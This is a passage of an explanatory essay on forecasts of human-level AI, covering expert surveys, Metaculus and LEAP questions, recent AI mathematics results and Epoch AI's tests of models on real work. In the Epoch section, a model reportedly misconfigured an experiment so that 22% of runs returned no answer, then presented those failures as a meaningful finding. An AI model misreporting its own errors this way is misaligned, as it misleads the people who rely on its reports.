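| Do every task | At most 30% | At most 20% | At most 25% |

The average probability is 40% for each task but at most 25% for human-level AI. Researchers disagree widely about which tasks are hard, so their average date for human-level AI should be well after the latest date for any single task.

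The rule holds exactly only if the same people answer every question. In the 2023 survey, partly different groups of researchers answered the questions about each task and about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so chance alone could reverse the order of two dates that are close together.

### The unsolved problem that came after HLMI

The 2023 respondents expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 2045, reach high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2047 and solve a long-unsolved mathematics problem in 2050. If HLMI includes every task, its date should be no earlier than the date for the unsolved problem.

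These forecasts can be reconciled, because HLMI requires machines to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", and human workers had not solved the remaining Millennium problems. A machine that failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, would have done no worse than human mathematicians. On this reading, HLMI could arrive with all of these problems still open.

But HLMI could not come long before a solution. Mathematicians sometimes solve famous problems, and the milestone requires only one from a list. Machines that did mathematical research better and more cheaply than people could work on the whole list at once in huge numbers, so they should solve one fairly soon. Three years is a reasonable guess for how long that would take. It is also a small difference between two distant dates forecast by different groups of people. The forecasts for HLMI and the mathematics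 problem therefore do not clearly contradict each other.

Two other answers are harder to defend. The chart of 2023 forecasts in Grace and colleagues puts the full automation of surgeons and of AI researchers later than both HLMI and the mathematics problem. People already do both jobs, so HLMI, which is better than people at every task, must be able to do them.

Forecasts for HLMI also changed separately from those for the tasks. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved earlier by an average of one year. Among respondents who named years for fixed probabilities, the expected wait for HLMI fell by about 12 years, but the expected wait for publishable theorems hardly changed. Researchers evidently don't date HLMI by estimating when its hardest parts will be possible.

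AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, 24 years before the survey's 50% date for such a result. OpenAI's AI has also produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics and the subject of another Millennium problem. According to Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, physicists appointed by OpenAI have affirmed the Lean version, but the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased in mid-November. Yet few people would say that machines can now do everything else that humans can.

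The respondents put six tasks more than ten years away. Five can be done at a computer: solving a famous unsolved mathematics problem, proving publishable theorems, writing a machine learning paper, replicating one, and working out the physical laws of a virtual world. The sixth is wiring a new house, and better language models alone don't provide a robot that can do it. By the ordering argument, house wiring now limits the date of HLMI more than famous mathematics problems do.

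### The gap between every task and every job

The researchers gave much later dates for full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation instead of every task.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
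| Gap between the 50% dates | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |

The definitions give no obvious reason for a gap. An occupation is either a complicated task or a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

The gap is much smaller at the 10% level, between 10 and 21 years. This is partly because the forecasts are averaged. Suppose 40% of respondents think that full automation is centuries away. The averaged curve then reaches 10% when the other respondents' average is 17%, but it doesn't reach 50% until their average is 83%. A large minority who think automation is very remote can therefore delay the 50% date by decades while barely affecting the 10% date. But averaging doesn't explain why more people would think automation is very remote when asked about jobs than when asked about tasks.

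Wording is one possible explanation for the gap. Alexander compares the gap to a 2010 poll in which more people supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than the right of "homosexuals". A friendlier or more frightening word can sway people who have no settled view, and "full automation of labor" may sound more drastic than "high-level machine intelligence". Wording could easily account for some of the difference, but 69 years seems too large a gap for wording alone to explain.

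Respondents also had to assume that science continues without major disruption when answering the HLMI question, but not the FAOL question. This probably explains little of the gap between the two forecasts. If respondents were 80% sure of full automation by 2116 without such a disruption, they would need to put the chance of a disruption preventing it at nearly 40% to lower their forecast to 50%.

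The order of the questions is a better explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could take over from truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named and dated an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just written "80 years" for that occupation can hardly write "25 years" for all occupations. The HLMI question doesn't prompt respondents to look for the hardest task, so someone who pictures ordinary office work will give a date that is too early for "every task".

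People may also see a job as more than its tasks. The best evidence is the respondents' forecasts for their own profession. They expected AI to carry out a study and write a paper good enough for a leading machine learning conference before HLMI, but expected the automation of AI researchers well after it. They may have been thinking of other parts of the job, such as choosing problems, training students and persuading colleagues. Respondents were asked to ignore any advantage of simply being human and to consider what is feasible, not what society would adopt. But it is hard to imagine a hospital with no surgeons and not consider whether patients would accept it.

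The survey can't separate these explanations, because the wording and the earlier questions changed together. Asking a random half of respondents about FAOL without first asking about particular jobs would show how much those earlier questions affect the forecasts.

For a third estimate, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, and extended that progress in a straight line. The median area would reach human level in 19 years, or about 2042. This is close to the HLMI date of 2047, but it doesn't show that 2047 is a better forecast than 2116, because HLMI requires the slowest area to reach human level, not just the typical one.

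The forecasts for full automation of labor (FAOL) are more coherent than the other set, since they fall later than the forecasts for every listed job. They may still be less accurate. When respondents named occupations that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose ones in computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. AI has since made some of its fastest progress in computing and mathematics. If respondents gave late FAOL dates largely because they believed programmers and mathematicians would be hard to replace, they relied on a poor guess about which jobs are hard to automate.

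### Questions that define general AI as a list of milestones

No one can test an AI on every task, so some forecasting questions use a short list instead. Metaculus has two popular questions like this, and each had thousands of forecasts when Alexander described them in 2023. The easier one requires an AI to pass the SAT, a US college entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one requires it to build a Lego set, do well in interviews for programming jobs and give expert answers in any field. In both, the AI must also explain its choices to judges and pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a person.

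Such questions can resolve in a way that "human-level" can't, but they are hard to forecast because the chance of meeting every condition depends on how the conditions are related. Suppose there are four milestones, each with an 80% chance by 2030. If they are independent, the chance of all four is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

The chance that all four milestones are met is 80% if they always succeed or fail together. It could be as low as 20% if no two ever fail together, because the four 20% chances of failure then add up to an 80% chance that one of them fails.

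The range widens quickly as the list gets longer. If 39 tasks each have an 80% chance of being completed, the chance of completing all of them is 80% if either all are completed or none are, but only about 1 in 6,000 if the tasks are independent. For an even chance of completing all 39 independent tasks, each would need a probability of about 98%.

Real milestones are partly correlated. Expert questions, programming interviews and the Turing test all depend heavily on language models, so an advance in one usually means an advance in the others. Lego also needs a capable robot hand. If the first three are either all met or all missed, and Lego is independent of them, four milestones with an 80% chance each have a joint chance of 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

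How much evidence a reached milestone provides also depends on how closely the milestones are linked. If four milestones each have an 80% chance of being reached and are independent, reaching one raises the chance of reaching all four from 41% to 51%. If either all four are reached or none are, reaching one raises that chance from 80% to 100%. Much of the disagreement about what AI's mathematical results imply for human-level AI is about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

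A list also creates a practical problem, because someone has to build one system that does everything on it and then test that system. Alexander quotes a leading Metaculus forecaster who was less worried about whether an AI could pass all the tests within a decade than about whether any AI would take them. Few labs have a reason to test their best language model on building with Lego, just as few had a reason to enter the Angry Birds competition.

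Forecasts on these questions have moved a lot. The forecast for the easier question started at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and then rose. It dropped sharply around April 2022, when Google described PaLM, a larger model whose results mostly confirmed what forecasters already knew about the benefits of size. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly affected it. Grace and colleagues report that Metaculus's median date for a general AI system was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025.

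Alexander notes that forecasts on the two questions have moved roughly together although the questions' lists of tasks differ, which suggests that forecasters were reacting to AI news in general. If so, the lists made the questions easier to resolve but didn't get people to think much harder about the individual tasks.

### Recent forecasts: 2030 or 2050

The most recent forecasts of human-level AI use different definitions, and they are about twenty years apart.

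| Forecasters | When they answered | What has to happen | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do every task, including physical ones | 2047 |
| AI Digest volunteers | Winter 2024–25 | AI is better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) | April–May 2026 | AI beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
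| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

LEAP defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system may cost up to five times as much as the human labour it replaces. A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute post that gives this definition instead describes the goal as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so panellists and readers may not all have had the same standard in mind.

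The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, with 2050 as the median date if it does. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, rather than 50%. Experts put 75% of the conditional probability before 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. Combining medians this way is approximate, because each may come from a different person.

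Panellists also had to predict the panel's opinion, because the question resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists. An earlier LEAP question asked what share of panellists in 2030 would say that progress had been rapid. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* makes a related objection, that a forecast of this share is not a probability of rapid progress. Suppose all panellists see a 40% chance of rapid progress and expect the panel to agree afterwards on what happened. They should then expect the share to be close to either 0% or 100%, and their best median forecast is close to 0%.

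The AGI question is less vulnerable because forecasters estimate the probability of a majority rather than the size of a share. But a panel could take years to agree that a system meets such a demanding definition, and the 2050 date includes that delay.

The definitions don't easily explain a difference of twenty years. The AI Digest definition covers every cognitive task, while LEAP's allows the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job, so in that respect LEAP's panel gave a later date for an easier goal. LEAP also sets a higher professional standard and requires a vote, which would make its date later, but probably not by two decades.

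### Does accuracy on milestones carry over?

The AI Digest volunteers were about right in their benchmark forecasts for 2025. Their organisers at the AI Futures Project write that this would "naively" suggest that AI is roughly on course to reach human level in 2030.

Their own results justify the word "naively", because volunteers who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. A result can favour one forecaster over another only if they predicted it differently. Two people can agree that a coding score will reach 80% next year and disagree by decades about how much longer human-level AI will take. Good benchmark forecasts show that the volunteers followed the field closely, but are almost no evidence that human-level AI will arrive by 2030 rather than 2050.

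LEAP's members have a weaker short-term record, because they underestimated progress in mathematics, contest programming and time horizons. This is only a modest reason to suspect that 2050 is too late. In the same survey, the superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, but expected AGI only in 2047. If they were wrong about software by a year or two, most of the 19-year gap would remain, because it covers all the work other than software.

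The panel at least puts the goals in the right order, with a Millennium problem before AGI. In 2025 the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving or helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. In the spring 2026 forecast, AGI has only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. Medians hide a lot of variation, though. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

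The panel's broader expectations have also changed less than one might expect from the news. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both surveys, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The second survey closed before OpenAI's agents settled Navier–Stokes, so its results don't include any reaction to that.

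The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a more direct test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that its experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the short-term questions. The two groups had nevertheless disagreed widely about the long term. Grace and colleagues put the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

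Because the two groups' short-term scores were equal, they give little reason to trust one group's long-term estimate over the other's. The experts did better on the four AI questions, but four questions are too few to show whose estimate is more credible. The groups' long-term disagreement was also about extinction, not when human-level AI would arrive, so even a clear difference in scores would have been limited evidence on arrival dates.

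### The argument that success will spread

If reaching one milestone means that AI will soon reach the others, its mathematical results are strong evidence that human-level AI is near. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, made this argument after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He expects the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". That would include AI research, because many improvements are easy to test, such as a training method that lowers a model's loss or code that runs faster. Better AI would then help build still better AI, which could speed up progress on everything else.

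Yudkowsky also notes that, for decades, people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of very advanced AI. He is answering sceptics who could say, after earlier results, that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it and that people only noticed the successes.

This is a good answer to the charge of selecting easy problems within mathematics, but it is less convincing about whether the results extend to other work, because mathematics has an unusually good test. Lean can check a proof of any length without error, and an AI can try again as many times as needed. By contrast, testing an idea for training a large model can take weeks and cost millions of dollars, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. An expert also guided the Riemann proof, so it is weaker evidence about AI working alone than the results on Navier–Stokes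 or VP versus VNP.

AI researchers have been divided on whether AI will speed up its own development. Grace and colleagues asked them how likely this claim was to be broadly correct: once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress will become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer in both 2022 and 2023 was "about even chance". When asked about specific periods, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of a dramatic acceleration within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 80% within thirty.

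Even if AI research speeds up, HLMI would not follow at once, because physical jobs need robots that people have to design, build and test in the real world. The argument that faster AI research would soon lead to HLMI is therefore stronger for definitions limited to cognitive work, such as the one the AI Digest volunteers used, than for the surveys' definition, which covers "every task".

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

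The main evidence on the other side comes from ordinary professional work, where nobody can write an automatic test for a good result. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had a list of requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI.

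The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of these models' work if an employee had submitted it.

A benchmark would not easily catch the models' mistakes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite receiving many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

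Epoch repeated the test in November with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, not even the two at the top of its general index of AI capabilities. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on the index. This is good evidence that models with similar general benchmark scores can differ greatly at real work.

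A model that meets 82% of requirements may still complete few tasks, because a task with many requirements, like a question with many milestones, depends on every one being met. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 82% of the time. It would complete the task only 14% of the time. At 97% per requirement, it would complete the task 74% of the time. The number of completed tasks can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly, so a result of zero is weak evidence that success is far away.

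Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Progress on other tasks has also been sudden. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models now win more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that models could barely beat six months earlier. Training a model to recognise that its own chart is cluttered may take longer, though, because charts have no outcome as clear as winning a game.

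The test covers one organisation's work, and Epoch set the standard itself. But a less formal trial showed similar weaknesses. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, had early access to Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he calls it "almost" AGI, by which he means as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. It turned a small keyboard into a games console on the first attempt, with no public instructions to work from. However, when he asked it to recreate a famously demanding literature course as an enjoyable website, the first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was childish. Each correction took minutes, though he had to notice the problems himself.

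Low scores on new benchmarks are weaker evidence of a gap between AI and people. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test of high-value work in fields such as chip design, law and biology, on which the best model scored 12%. Benchmark designers often choose problems that current models fail, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. Without a score for human professionals on the same tasks, the 12% doesn't show how far AI is from matching them.

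The two sides are partly describing different kinds of work. AI's success in mathematics makes rapid progress likely wherever a computer can check the result, including in a good deal of AI research. Epoch's results suggest slower progress where someone has to decide what is worth doing or whether it is good enough. Mollick adds that using a computer is only part of most jobs. A forecaster who expects human-level AI in 2030 has to believe that AI will learn this kind of judgement within a few years, or that faster AI research will produce a way to teach it.
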